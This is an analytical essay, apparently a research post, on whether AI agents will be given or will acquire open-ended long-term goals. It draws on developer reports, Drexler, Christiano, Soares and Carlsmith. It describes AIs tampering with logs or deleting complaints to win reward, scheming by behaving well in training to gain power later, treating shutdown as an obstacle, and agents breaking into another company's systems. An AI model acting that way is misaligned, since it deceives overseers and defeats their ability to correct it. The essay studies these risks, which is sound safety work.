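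| Work that Claude "leads", 26 percent in August 2026 | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | People | Yes, task by task |
| Fully autonomous work at Anthropic, none in August 2026 | Finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution | The agent | One for each problem, but the agent could then find another |

The intern and the forecast for 2027 are about longer tasks. An intern in OpenAI's sense works under human direction on a task that somebody has already defined, and a task worth three days of a researcher's time still has an end. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while agents take on bounded pieces. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. That is a lot of delegation, but the figure combines the work of many agents and doesn't show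 how long-term any of their objectives were.

Anthropic's forecast extrapolates METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. If the trend holds, in 2026 models could become able to complete tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Customers could still choose to use that ability only for work with a deliverable.

Other long runs that developers describe also have fixed ends. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a Claude model designed proteins against 15 targets. It worked on each target in several 24-hour sessions, with little human involvement after the opening prompt, and about 35 percent of its designs were hits. This work resembles the scientific experiments on Carlsmith's list, which have the most natural end point of any item there. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* describes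 advice to scientists that they can leave an agent to work for several days if the task is well scoped and measurable.

Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, no longer writes prompts for it. He says his job is now to write "loops", small systems that keep an agent working until it meets a defined condition (Buntz, 2026). A loop can run for a very long time, but whoever writes it has to decide what counts as finished. If they choose a condition that is never met, such as a website having no more bugs, they have given the agent a standing mandate, perhaps by accident.

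### Vaguer requests that still end

Developers are also giving their agents vaguer requests, which is different from giving them objectives without an end. Anthropic explains the change by comparing Claude with an employee who gains experience. A junior engineer gets a request to fix a broken export button. Later, the same engineer might get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now handle goals without a method but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

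Anthropic calls a task "open-ended" when the engineer can't say beforehand what the answer will look like. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The task was very open in Xu and colleagues' sense, but it ended with the fix.

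The 26 percent figure reflects the same sort of change on a larger scale. At the "leads" level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development was at that level in February, so the shift toward vaguer requests has been fast. But this evidence comes from a prototype index that Anthropic built from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, and its staff are probably among the most enthusiastic users of agents. A retailer or a hospital may be years behind, or may never want to work that way.

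In a project from April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other over 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which set a maximum score in advance, so even this project had a fixed objective and a completion point.

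### Who would choose the next problem

OpenAI's automated researcher is the aim closest to an open-ended objective. The company wants a system that can work under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Read literally, this goal has no end point, since more progress will always be possible. Fortune (2026), reporting on the announcement, described the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. That goes further than OpenAI, which promises supervision but doesn't specify who would pick the projects. OpenAI does say that people "still" set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But this describes its practice in 2026, and a supervisor can approve projects without having chosen them.

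According to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), Pachocki's hopes go further, to a whole research lab in a data centre with systems that can work indefinitely. Even such a lab need not have an open-ended objective. It could run indefinitely by working through one bounded project after another, as many human labs do, with people choosing each project.

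The choice of project matters because it changes which resources are useful to the agent. Like Claude during the Bun port, an agent that receives projects one at a time has no use for anything that arrives after the current job ends. An agent responsible for the lab's progress over the years could be running the same experiments this week, but it would benefit from anything that sped up future projects, including a larger budget, more data and a say in what the lab works on.

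OpenAI's records give some idea of who makes these choices now. The company sorted the text its agents produced for researchers between January and August into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research (deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results). Work in every phase grew. Outside coding, the largest increases were in technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision between two projects might take a paragraph and the code for either could take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore make many of the decisions before the share changed much. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, though the company has reasons to be reassuring.

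Anthropic expects that people will probably keep setting research directions and judging results for now, while agents do most of the remaining work. It also describes a future in which AI systems design and train their own successors and people move to oversight and verification. Continually producing better successors is an open-ended task, unlike training a single one. Anthropic doesn't call this future inevitable, and it worries that small alignment failures could compound from one model to the next.

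Whether agents could take over the choice of problems depends partly on skill. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research judgement, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. That may well be right, but a company's owners don't usually let even their ablest manager decide what the company is for, because the answer depends on what the owners want, and a better manager can't work that out for them. Companies might quite readily let agents choose experiments while still choosing the aims themselves.

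Some of the benefits OpenAI hopes for imply work without an end. It suggests that more capable systems could secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Defending a power grid is never finished, and a grid operator would surely want a defender that prepared for next year's attacks as well as today's. Defense may be more likely than research to lead to open-ended objectives, because a defender that stops for instructions gives the attacker time.

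### The brakes of 2026

Developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy while it strengthened its security and monitoring. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply. On 7 August, the company added restrictions on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

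Data from the week after the restrictions supports Carlsmith's view that the incentives are strong. The computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that new controls on one use of computing power will push it into others. The data covers only one week at one company, and it concerns training rather than what customers delegate. Still, it suggests that a restriction on one kind of agent would move a lot of the work elsewhere.

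Anthropic's position on pausing also shows the pressure of competition. In June Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. Anthropic's own wording is more conditional. It wants the world to have the option of a pause, and expects it would join one if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and could prove it. It thinks a pause by a single lab would mostly change who was in front, because whoever continued "could inherit the lead". Carlsmith uses much the same reasoning to predict that firms will automate more fully than they might like.

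In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary describes mixed responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

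These pauses and proposals concern how fast models improve and how securely companies train them, so people could still give existing agents any objective they liked. Luna, the agent Andon Labs put in charge of a shop, ran on an ordinary commercial model, and a pause in training the next one would not have prevented that. Anthropic expects that even if models stopped improving today, companies would keep finding uses for the ones they have, until a firm of 100 people could do the work of 1,000. A slowdown could delay open-ended delegation if buyers are waiting for more reliable agents, but it might make little difference if they are mainly waiting to learn what current agents can do. Cohen and colleagues proposed banning a kind of agent, which would affect open-ended delegation more directly, at least for agents capable enough to fall under the ban.

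OpenAI has since asked AI labs, in a November update, to track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. According to iXBT's Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI stressed that this request did not mean it intended AI to become fully autonomous in its own development. That statement is weaker than a promise not to build such a system, but it makes it harder to treat the March 2028 target as a plan to let AI choose research aims.

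The same update contains good evidence of demand. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. People who would make that trade are likely to delegate as much as their agents can handle. But they also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, and they thought they were better than the agents at picking promising directions. One, who works on the first stage of training, was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

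## The view that long work will stay divided into bounded tasks

OpenAI's researchers may lose their edge in choosing directions, but as long as people make those choices, agents can carry out a long project without any objective beyond their current task. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues for organising AI this way in the book-length *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and returns the result. He says that together the services could do everything a single general agent could, including developing new services. Some of them could be agents, but none would need goals for the world as a whole.

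### Drexler's services

Drexler accepts that resources and survival help with many goals, but he limits the claim to "goals of indefinite scope and duration". However intelligent it is, a system that translates a sentence has no use for resources or survival once it has finished. In support, he cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. Drexler points out that the thesis, often cited to warn that a brilliant system could have terrible goals, equally allows a brilliant system whose only goal is to translate one page.

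A narrow task can still lack a natural limit. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would help a machine play the best possible game of chess. The game ends after a few dozen moves, but "best possible" sets no limit on the resources used to play it. Drexler answers that real tasks come with limits on cost and time, and that developers who optimise a system for such a task will suppress effort spent on anything else. The agent with 600 steps to finish its job had such a limit, and it gained nothing by preparing more than the deadline required. But optimising for economy discourages only the use of resources that somebody counts, so it won't discourage a system from using another department's computers if that use isn't counted.

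Drexler's main example of planning is engineering design. One service discusses with the client what to build, another turns the discussion into technical specifications, and another generates designs, simulates them and scores them. Each passes its output to the next, as the departments of an engineering firm already do. People guide the process and judge the results.

Drexler treats medical research the same way. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers are unlikely to build one system that learns all of cancer research as a single task. Different systems could develop techniques, run experiments, model cells, allocate money and review proposals. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of clinical work, so oversight is part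 of the job and doesn't merely slow it down.

Drexler also answers the worry that competition will push people out of decisions. He accepts that this worry is justified in missile defence and financial trading, where a slow decision loses. He argues that strategy is different because people form strategic plans over months or years, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. A hurried executive could scan the options and pick one by instinct. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop and still provides for an immediate response, so slow planning doesn't prevent fast action.

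Drexler's argument is persuasive about choosing aims but less so about day-to-day management. He allows that a strategy people have approved could leave a system great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. The more flexibility a strategy leaves, and the more ordinary the circumstances, the closer it comes to a standing mandate. For example, an owner who approves a plan for an agent to run a shop as it sees fit for three years has made one strategic choice and left the later decisions to the agent.

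Drexler expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also imagines that a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He claims only that useful work doesn't require open-ended objectives. Somebody who wants Branwen's money pump may find a menu of excellent options a poor substitute, because choosing from it takes attention.

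*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler's term) says that *Reframing Superintelligence* said too little about foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. In his review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that he had expected specialised systems, but argued that a general model can fill narrow roles well. He still thought the world looked like one of AI services, but he now considered general agents likely to arrive and easier to build than he had thought, because a language model can play a system with a bounded goal or one planning world conquest, depending on the prompt. If so, a sentence of instructions may be enough to turn a bounded service into an agent with an open-ended objective.

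### Training on results that arrive soon

Drexler's argument is mostly about what buyers need. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman add an argument about training. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits soon after the work is done. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in this sense, even if the bridge stands for a century, because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. They wouldn't call it a short-term goal to devise a strategy for maximising a company's value over a decade, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

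Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and that somebody may build a system with long-term goals. They doubt that such systems would dominate all others, because any AI trying to take control would face people with powerful short-term AIs of their own. Being better than unaided humans wouldn't be enough. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI.

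Barak and Edelman expect the human-led company to stay competitive partly because long-term success is hard to train for. Suppose an agent receives a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of learning anything useful then shrinks exponentially with the length of the series. If the chance of a dead end is 1 percent per action, an agent gets through 100 actions about 37 percent of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. Training for chess avoids much of this problem because the program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on results that arrive quickly.

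They also think that extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods all forecasts drift toward the seasonal average. As further evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance examinations, on which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and future doctors about 1.2 above it. An AI adviser could still help an executive by explaining, for instance, that selling at a loss would raise market share. But an AI chief executive's best strategy might have no explanation short enough for the board to check, so the board would have to trust it blindly.

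The Swedish figures are weak support. Companies also choose executives for experience and abilities that an army test doesn't measure, and the high pay of executives who are also unusually clever could equally suggest that ability matters a lot. The argument is also about who would win, not what people will delegate. An owner might hire an AI manager that was no better than a human one because it was cheaper or could work around the clock. Andon Labs gave Luna a shop without evidence that an AI would run it well.

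Barak and Edelman's claim about training is also dated. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but by 2026 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy.

### Why short tasks might still produce long-term goals

Training only on short tasks might not give AI systems only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman consider an AI that writes software and the tests for its later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then earn easy high scores. But if training rewards each task separately, it doesn't favour this sacrifice. They argue that training on short tasks will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal correlates with scoring well on the tasks. They acknowledge in a footnote that long-term goals could arise by accident, but they expect preventing this to be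 easier than aligning an AI built to care about the long term.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He accepted that AI's relative strength would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could delay the worst dangers significantly, though not forever. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one way AI could come to have long-term goals, in which developers train for them because they want a long-term planner, and he described two others.

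In one of them, a business trains an AI to write code. Reviewers could judge the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running it is a better test, especially if the AI knows more than the reviewers, but it also rewards the AI for altering logs or deleting complaints. Suppose the business discovers some of this tampering weeks later, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later catch. In the second case, training would have given the AI a goal that extends weeks past the end of the task, even though each task still lasted an hour. Christiano guessed there was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

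The other route starts with an AI that has somehow acquired a long-term goal. If the AI understands training, it has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change the goal. Many long-term goals would give it this reason, but few short-term goals other than scoring well would lead to the same behaviour. High scores on short tasks therefore can't show which kind of goal an AI has. Christiano called this risk speculative, and put the chance that it would become serious in time to matter, and resist simple fixes, at about 25 percent. This risk could arise even with short training episodes, and long ones may bring a risk of their own.

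Barak replied with a view much like Drexler's. A software company might aim to be profitable in ten years, but its managers would give developers clear targets such as a faster website. One AI might propose a feature, another write it and another test it, each with its own measure of success. Likewise, he expected a self-driving car to cross the United States by dividing the trip into short drives, not by being trained with a reward only for reaching Los Angeles.

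Christiano also expected people to divide the work, but partly because they wouldn't trust any of the systems. He compared the arrangement to people who know nothing about software supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today. He thought it might work, depending on how much more skilled the engineers were than their supervisors.

These objections are more about the goals AIs acquire than the tasks people give them. A company could assign only one-hour tasks, as Barak expected, and still end up with an AI that had goals for the next month.

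### How much short-term AIs could do

In his later report *Scheming AIs*, about AIs that might behave well in training to gain power afterwards, Carlsmith asks whether people need AIs with long-term goals. He thinks research on making AI safe mostly doesn't require them. A system with only short-term goals could write papers while people and other AIs supervise it, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security. Whether people can reward such work accurately is a separate problem.

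Short-term AIs may also be able to achieve some long-term goals that people can't reach alone. Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The AI proposes a plan, then proposes each next step as things change, and cares only about the reward for its current proposal. If the person can recognise good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the AI as a series of separate agents, each concerned with a brief moment, rather than one agent with a year-long goal. If the person judges badly, the likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, which is much less alarming than a plan to seize power.

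Carlsmith himself lists reasons the example's assumptions might not hold. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to control which goals an AI ends up with, which is also Christiano's worry. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. A competitor who trained long-term agents directly might get better results. Carlsmith considers all of these fair concerns, but the short-term system still seems quite a bit safer to him.

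An AI that cares only about its next reward also has no concern for harm that comes much later. Developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years, and they don't want an agent to finish an afternoon's task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. Carlsmith hopes the people in charge could guard against such harm by thinking about the consequences themselves. Otherwise the AI would need some concern for the distant future, though wanting to avoid causing a particular harm is far less demanding than aiming to maximise profit for a century.

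Carlsmith concludes that people might well train AIs with long-term goals anyway, because people want things like the highest possible profit for their company in a year. He notes that this is still far from wanting to determine the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion.

### How a current system divides a request

Some developers divide long requests for the more practical reason that models lose track of them. An agent that researches a topic on the web might forget an early formatting instruction by the time it edits the document. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness (software that organises a model's work) built to prevent this. The harness keeps the original request and has the model divide it into an ordered list of up to six subtasks. The model works through the list using tools such as web search and a file editor. After each subtask, it passes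 on a short answer and any files, but not the full record of what it did. Finally, the harness combines the results, checks them against the original request and sends any faults back for repair.

Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on 104 everyday tasks from work, study and life, using another model as the judge. They also ran it without the division into subtasks, without the final check, and without either:

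| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time | Perfect scores | Scores of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 52 | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 58 | 5 |

Dividing the work helped, but checking the result against the whole request helped just as much and added far less time. The version with only the final check scored higher than the full version on 17 of the tasks. If models get better at remembering instructions, this reason for dividing their work may weaken, though people may still find smaller pieces easier to supervise.

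Zheng and colleagues call these requests "open-ended", but each ends in a deliverable, such as a report or slide deck, and a run can last at most two hours. Their results therefore don't show how the method would handle a request with no end.

### Where an open-ended objective goes

If someone asked a harness like this to keep a shop profitable, the shop would still need running after the model finished its six subtasks, so something would have to keep writing new lists of subtasks. The open-ended objective would belong to whatever writes those lists.

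In the example of the shop that could spend ten days finding cheaper suppliers, an agent given a new subtask each morning to earn as much as possible that day will never look for suppliers, because the search earns nothing that day. But if a planner sets the subtasks and its objective is to maximize the year's takings, it will assign the search on each of the first ten mornings. By the end of the year, the shop will have earned exactly as much as it would have under a single agent with the planner's objective. The shop prepares for the future just as much, even though every subtask lasts one day and no worker has an objective beyond that day.

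So dividing the work moves the incentive to whoever plans it without making it smaller. How much this matters for safety depends on who does the planning:

| Who writes the next subtask | Where the open-ended objective lies | Who gains from preparing for later |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | With the owner | The owner |
| An AI rewarded for the owner's approval of each step | With the owner, if the owner judges well | Mostly the owner |
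| An AI pursuing the shop's long-term profit | With the planning AI | The planning AI |
| A fixed program that repeats a task | In the schedule | No part of the system |

Drexler's services and Carlsmith's billion-dollar adviser belong in the first two rows. The chief-executive agent in Anthropic's shop experiment is closest to the third, because it set bounded targets to fulfil a mandate to make profits. Bun's fuzzer belongs in the fourth. It may run for years, but neither the fuzzer nor the agent that fixes each bug has an objective that a bigger budget next year would help it achieve.

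Systems in the fourth row could still grow. Drexler expects successful services to attract more resources because people keep using them, without any service planning it. He doesn't think this makes the whole system an agent, but he says developers need to study how interactions between services might produce agent-like behaviour.

The rows can also overlap. OneDayAgent keeps the original request when it shortens the record of a long run. In a shop, a worker agent that knew the business was supposed to thrive for years might do more than its subtask required. OneDayAgent also uses one model to plan, work and check. If that model had acquired a long-term goal, it would still have that goal in each role. Drexler's defence against collusion between systems relies on components with different training and information, which reusing one model doesn't provide.

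Dividing the work does give people a list they can read. A full OneDayAgent run used about 52 tool calls on average, which few owners would examine, but anybody could read six subtasks before work began. The workflow Zheng and colleagues describe doesn't stop for anyone to read the list, and whether owners read such lists depends on how they use agents. Even a careful reader could miss a subtask's purpose, since "Find out when the neighbouring shops' leases end" might be ordinary research or the start of a plan to take over the street.

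## The view that long-horizon skill brings long-term goals whatever the task

A list of subtasks shows an owner which objectives an agent is working on, but not which goals it acquired in training. An assigned objective is a request that somebody wrote and can reread or replace. An acquired goal is one that training has disposed the model to pursue, and it persists when the request changes. Usually an acquired goal leads the model to pursue the assigned objective. For example, Claude ported Bun on request because training had given it something like a goal of doing what users ask. A model with no other acquired goal plans only as far ahead as its request requires. The third answer to the forecasting question is that training for long tasks gives models goals of their own that extend further than the request.

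### Soares's argument from obstacles

Nate Soares, who had warned about a system told to cure cancer, made the argument in a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He observed that the models of the time weren't good at long-horizon tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, and that they didn't act as though they wanted much. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

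He uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or internal states. He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

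Soares argues that a long task in the real world runs into surprises nobody can list beforehand. An agent that switched targets after each surprise would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target and finding other ways to reach it. That is what he means by wanting, so he thinks the connection between long-horizon skill and wanting is close to a tautology. He also points to people, who keep looking for a good meal even after hunting one kind of prey to extinction. On his account, wanting comes in degrees, and even a chess program has a little of it, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

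None of this is alarming if the agent wants what its user wants. Soares therefore adds a second claim, which he says he supports with even less argument, that the target an agent pursues so stubbornly need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its user requested. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible, but humans later invented birth control. They had wanted things like food, warmth and admiration, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Soares expects an AI's goals to be a similar tangle of things that went along with success in training. Such an AI would treat people's attempts to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

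### Whether skill at long tasks requires long-term wants

Paul Christiano, who had also disagreed with Barak and Edelman, objected to Soares's definition of wanting. He argued that a model that is good at saying which action would get the most X would probably be just as good at answering the same question about Y, so it is unclear that it wants either. By Soares's definition, a language model with tools already wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue. Its user can change that by rewriting the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses, because his definition covers objectives that a model is assigned, while the danger he describes comes from goals that a model acquires.

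Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, replied that a want people can see and control is still a want. He preferred to establish first that skill at long tasks comes with having wants, and then argue about whether future systems' wants would be visible and controllable. This order makes Soares's first claim easier to accept but leaves most of the disagreement about danger for later.

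Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He reasoned that earning high reward in a wide variety of situations favours a model that wants reward itself or something that reliably accompanies it. On his account, competence in general increases the risk, and skill at long tasks plays no special part. A model trained on thousands of different five-minute tasks could also acquire such a goal.

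Another commenter defended Soares with one of Soares's earlier arguments, that nobody can write out a complete plan for a biology research project, because each result changes what to do next and there are far too many possible results. Whatever carries out the project has to keep reasoning as it goes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked why people couldn't ask the reasoner for a good next action at every point. He imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews an hour of the AI's work at a time and rates how much it seems to help. An AI trained on those ratings would be more likely to want the rater's approval than the result in six months.

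Greenblatt thought people could build systems that achieve long-run goals even if the core components doing the work don't want any long-run result, as seems common in corporations. He accepted that some part of such a system would want things, but he doubted that those wants had to be long-run, and he thought their time horizon mattered a lot for how dangerous the system would be. He left open whether an AI that only tries to score well on hourly ratings would perform much worse.

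The comparison with corporations is only partly reassuring. Corporations lobby against rules and fight takeovers, although most of their employees would be content to do the day's work and go home. A commenter trying to state the case for Soares argued similarly that someone who examined only the language model inside an agent might find nothing worrying, while the model and the program that keeps prompting it could together behave like something with a worrying goal. But a person could at least inspect and change that program, which is much harder to do with a goal inside a trained network.

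A want can also be limited in scope. One commenter pointed out that a chess program will do nothing if somebody flips the board over, because it persists only within the game. An agent might likewise try forty ways to fix a bug without caring whether it will still be running tomorrow. Another commenter compared many of their own goals to an apple-pie business that forms when there is profit in it and closes when there isn't, without trying to perpetuate itself. Somebody replied that the owner presumably has a lasting want for money or status. For AI, the question is whether the model has a lasting goal of its own behind the temporary goals it takes up on request.

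Greenblatt said people had little reason to fear hidden objectives in the agents of 2023, because they had engineered the agents' long-run behaviour through prompts and software. He thought this would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. Kokotajlo agreed that such a change would make the agents' goals less transparent and controllable. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, but it's hard to say how much of an agent's skill at long tasks comes from it.

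### Carlsmith on longer training episodes

Soares's argument starts from the abilities of a finished agent, while Carlsmith looks at the training that produces one in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines an episode as the period whose outcomes training directly rewards or punishes the model for. An AI that behaves well in training to gain power afterwards would need a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after that period. Carlsmith asks whether training models for long tasks makes such goals more likely.

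He first considers training on long episodes, such as a calendar month. This training penalises the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions a month later. A model that cared only about its reward would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so would increase its reward within the month. But the training still wouldn't push the model to care about anything later. It would penalise the model for giving up reward this month for the sake of something next year, just as training on five-minute episodes would penalise a model for giving up reward for something next week.

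Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that, to scheme, an AI needs habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb about the future as well as a distant goal, and a model trained on month-long episodes would already have many of them. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this intuition. Simplicity doesn't seem to explain it, because even if "care about everything to come" is a simpler goal than "care until the 30th", a five-minute limit seems about as simple as a month-long one.

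The length of an episode can also be less clear than it looks. If a model wants its recorded reward never to be edited, it has a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely, even if its task took an hour. Carlsmith therefore advises care with any training that changes past rewards. This advice is awkward because a developer who discovers cheating weeks later will want to change the rewards given for it.

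### A year's profit is too slow to train on

Suppose a developer wants a model that maximises a company's profit over the next year. The direct method would be to let it run the company for a year, reward it according to the profit and repeat. Carlsmith observes that there isn't enough time for this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed an open model through its training, which took at least 1,375 steps of reinforcement learning. If each step had to wait for its episodes to end, 1,375 steps would take less than five days with five-minute episodes, about 115 years with month-long ones and 1,375 years with year-long ones. Running thousands of companies in parallel would provide more data for each step but wouldn't shorten the year. A simulated year would be quicker, but the model would learn only what the simulation included.

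Carlsmith sees two ways around the problem. In one, developers would build an agent out of trained components and assign it a long-term objective, such as the year's profit, in its instructions, without training it on whether it reached that goal. He thinks such an agent could still hide its intentions if it ended up with a bad goal, but that some worries about training a model toward the wrong goal apply less here, because the agent can read what its goal is.

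The alternative is to reward short stretches of work according to how likely they seem to lead to profit later. The model might learn to care about profit in a year or about the evaluator's opinion. Greenblatt, whose hourly ratings use this method, hoped for a model that cared about the opinion, but a developer who wants a self-directed manager would hope for one that cares about profit. That developer would be deliberately creating a beyond-episode goal, since the reward arrives months before the profit.

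Such a goal wouldn't necessarily lead the model to manipulate its training. If the evaluators are good judges and hard to fool, a model that simply works toward long-term profit will score at least as well as one that spends time thinking about evaluators. Carlsmith still sees a risk, partly because the training directs the model's thinking as far ahead as the evaluators look, even when the episode is short. Evaluators also have to guess, and they might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years without seeing whether it will also harm outsiders. Giving the reward after three years could separate the plans that harmed outsiders from those that didn't, while an early reward might treat both equally and so teach the wrong long-term goal.

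### Tests that could separate the three views

The view that people will assign longer objectives and the view that they will keep tasks bounded disagree about future requests, but both treat the request as what settles how far ahead an agent looks. If Soares is right, a model could differ from its request in ways that an experiment might detect:

| Experiment | If the request settles the horizon | If training for long tasks brings long-term goals |
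|---|---|---|
| Give a model one task that ends today and another with no end | It gathers lasting resources only for the task with no end | It gathers them during both, when it can |
| Give the same short task to a model trained on five-minute tasks and a model trained on week-long ones | Both stop when the work is done | The model trained on week-long tasks does more that pays off only later |
| Replace the objective halfway through | The agent drops the old aim | Some aim carries over to the new task |

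The two models being compared would need equally varied training tasks. Developers usually have reason to make training both longer and more varied, and on Christiano's account, variety alone could produce a goal that lasts beyond the request.

A capable model might also hide the evidence of its long-term goal by behaving well, so that training wouldn't change the goal, as Christiano warned Barak and Edelman. Carlsmith contrasts this with a model that wants to follow its curiosity only during the current episode. That model would do so openly in a test, even if that earned it less reward. He isn't sure that every model with long-term goals would hide them, but the ones that did would pass all three experiments.

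In the discussion of Soares's post, Alex Turner, who had proved the power-seeking theorems, asked for falsifiable predictions and offered his own. He gave a 70 percent chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, he was 85 percent confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could write them. He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter thought that almost the whole disagreement was over this definition, and that defining the term would take substantial scientific progress. The date has passed, but even excellent novels wouldn't settle Soares's claim without a way to measure whether the AI that wrote them wanted anything.

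### What recent training results add

An experiment by Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) supports Carlsmith's expectation that training on distant outcomes alone would be difficult. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, they tried to teach models to solve extremely hard mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced no progress. Rewarding segments of the work, using one reference solution per problem, produced improvements when the model could write at greater length. Something similar might help with other long tasks, but a reference solution is easier to obtain for a mathematics problem than for a year of running a business. To train a model to run a business, developers would have to rely more on an evaluator's guess about the future, which is the kind of training Carlsmith worries about.

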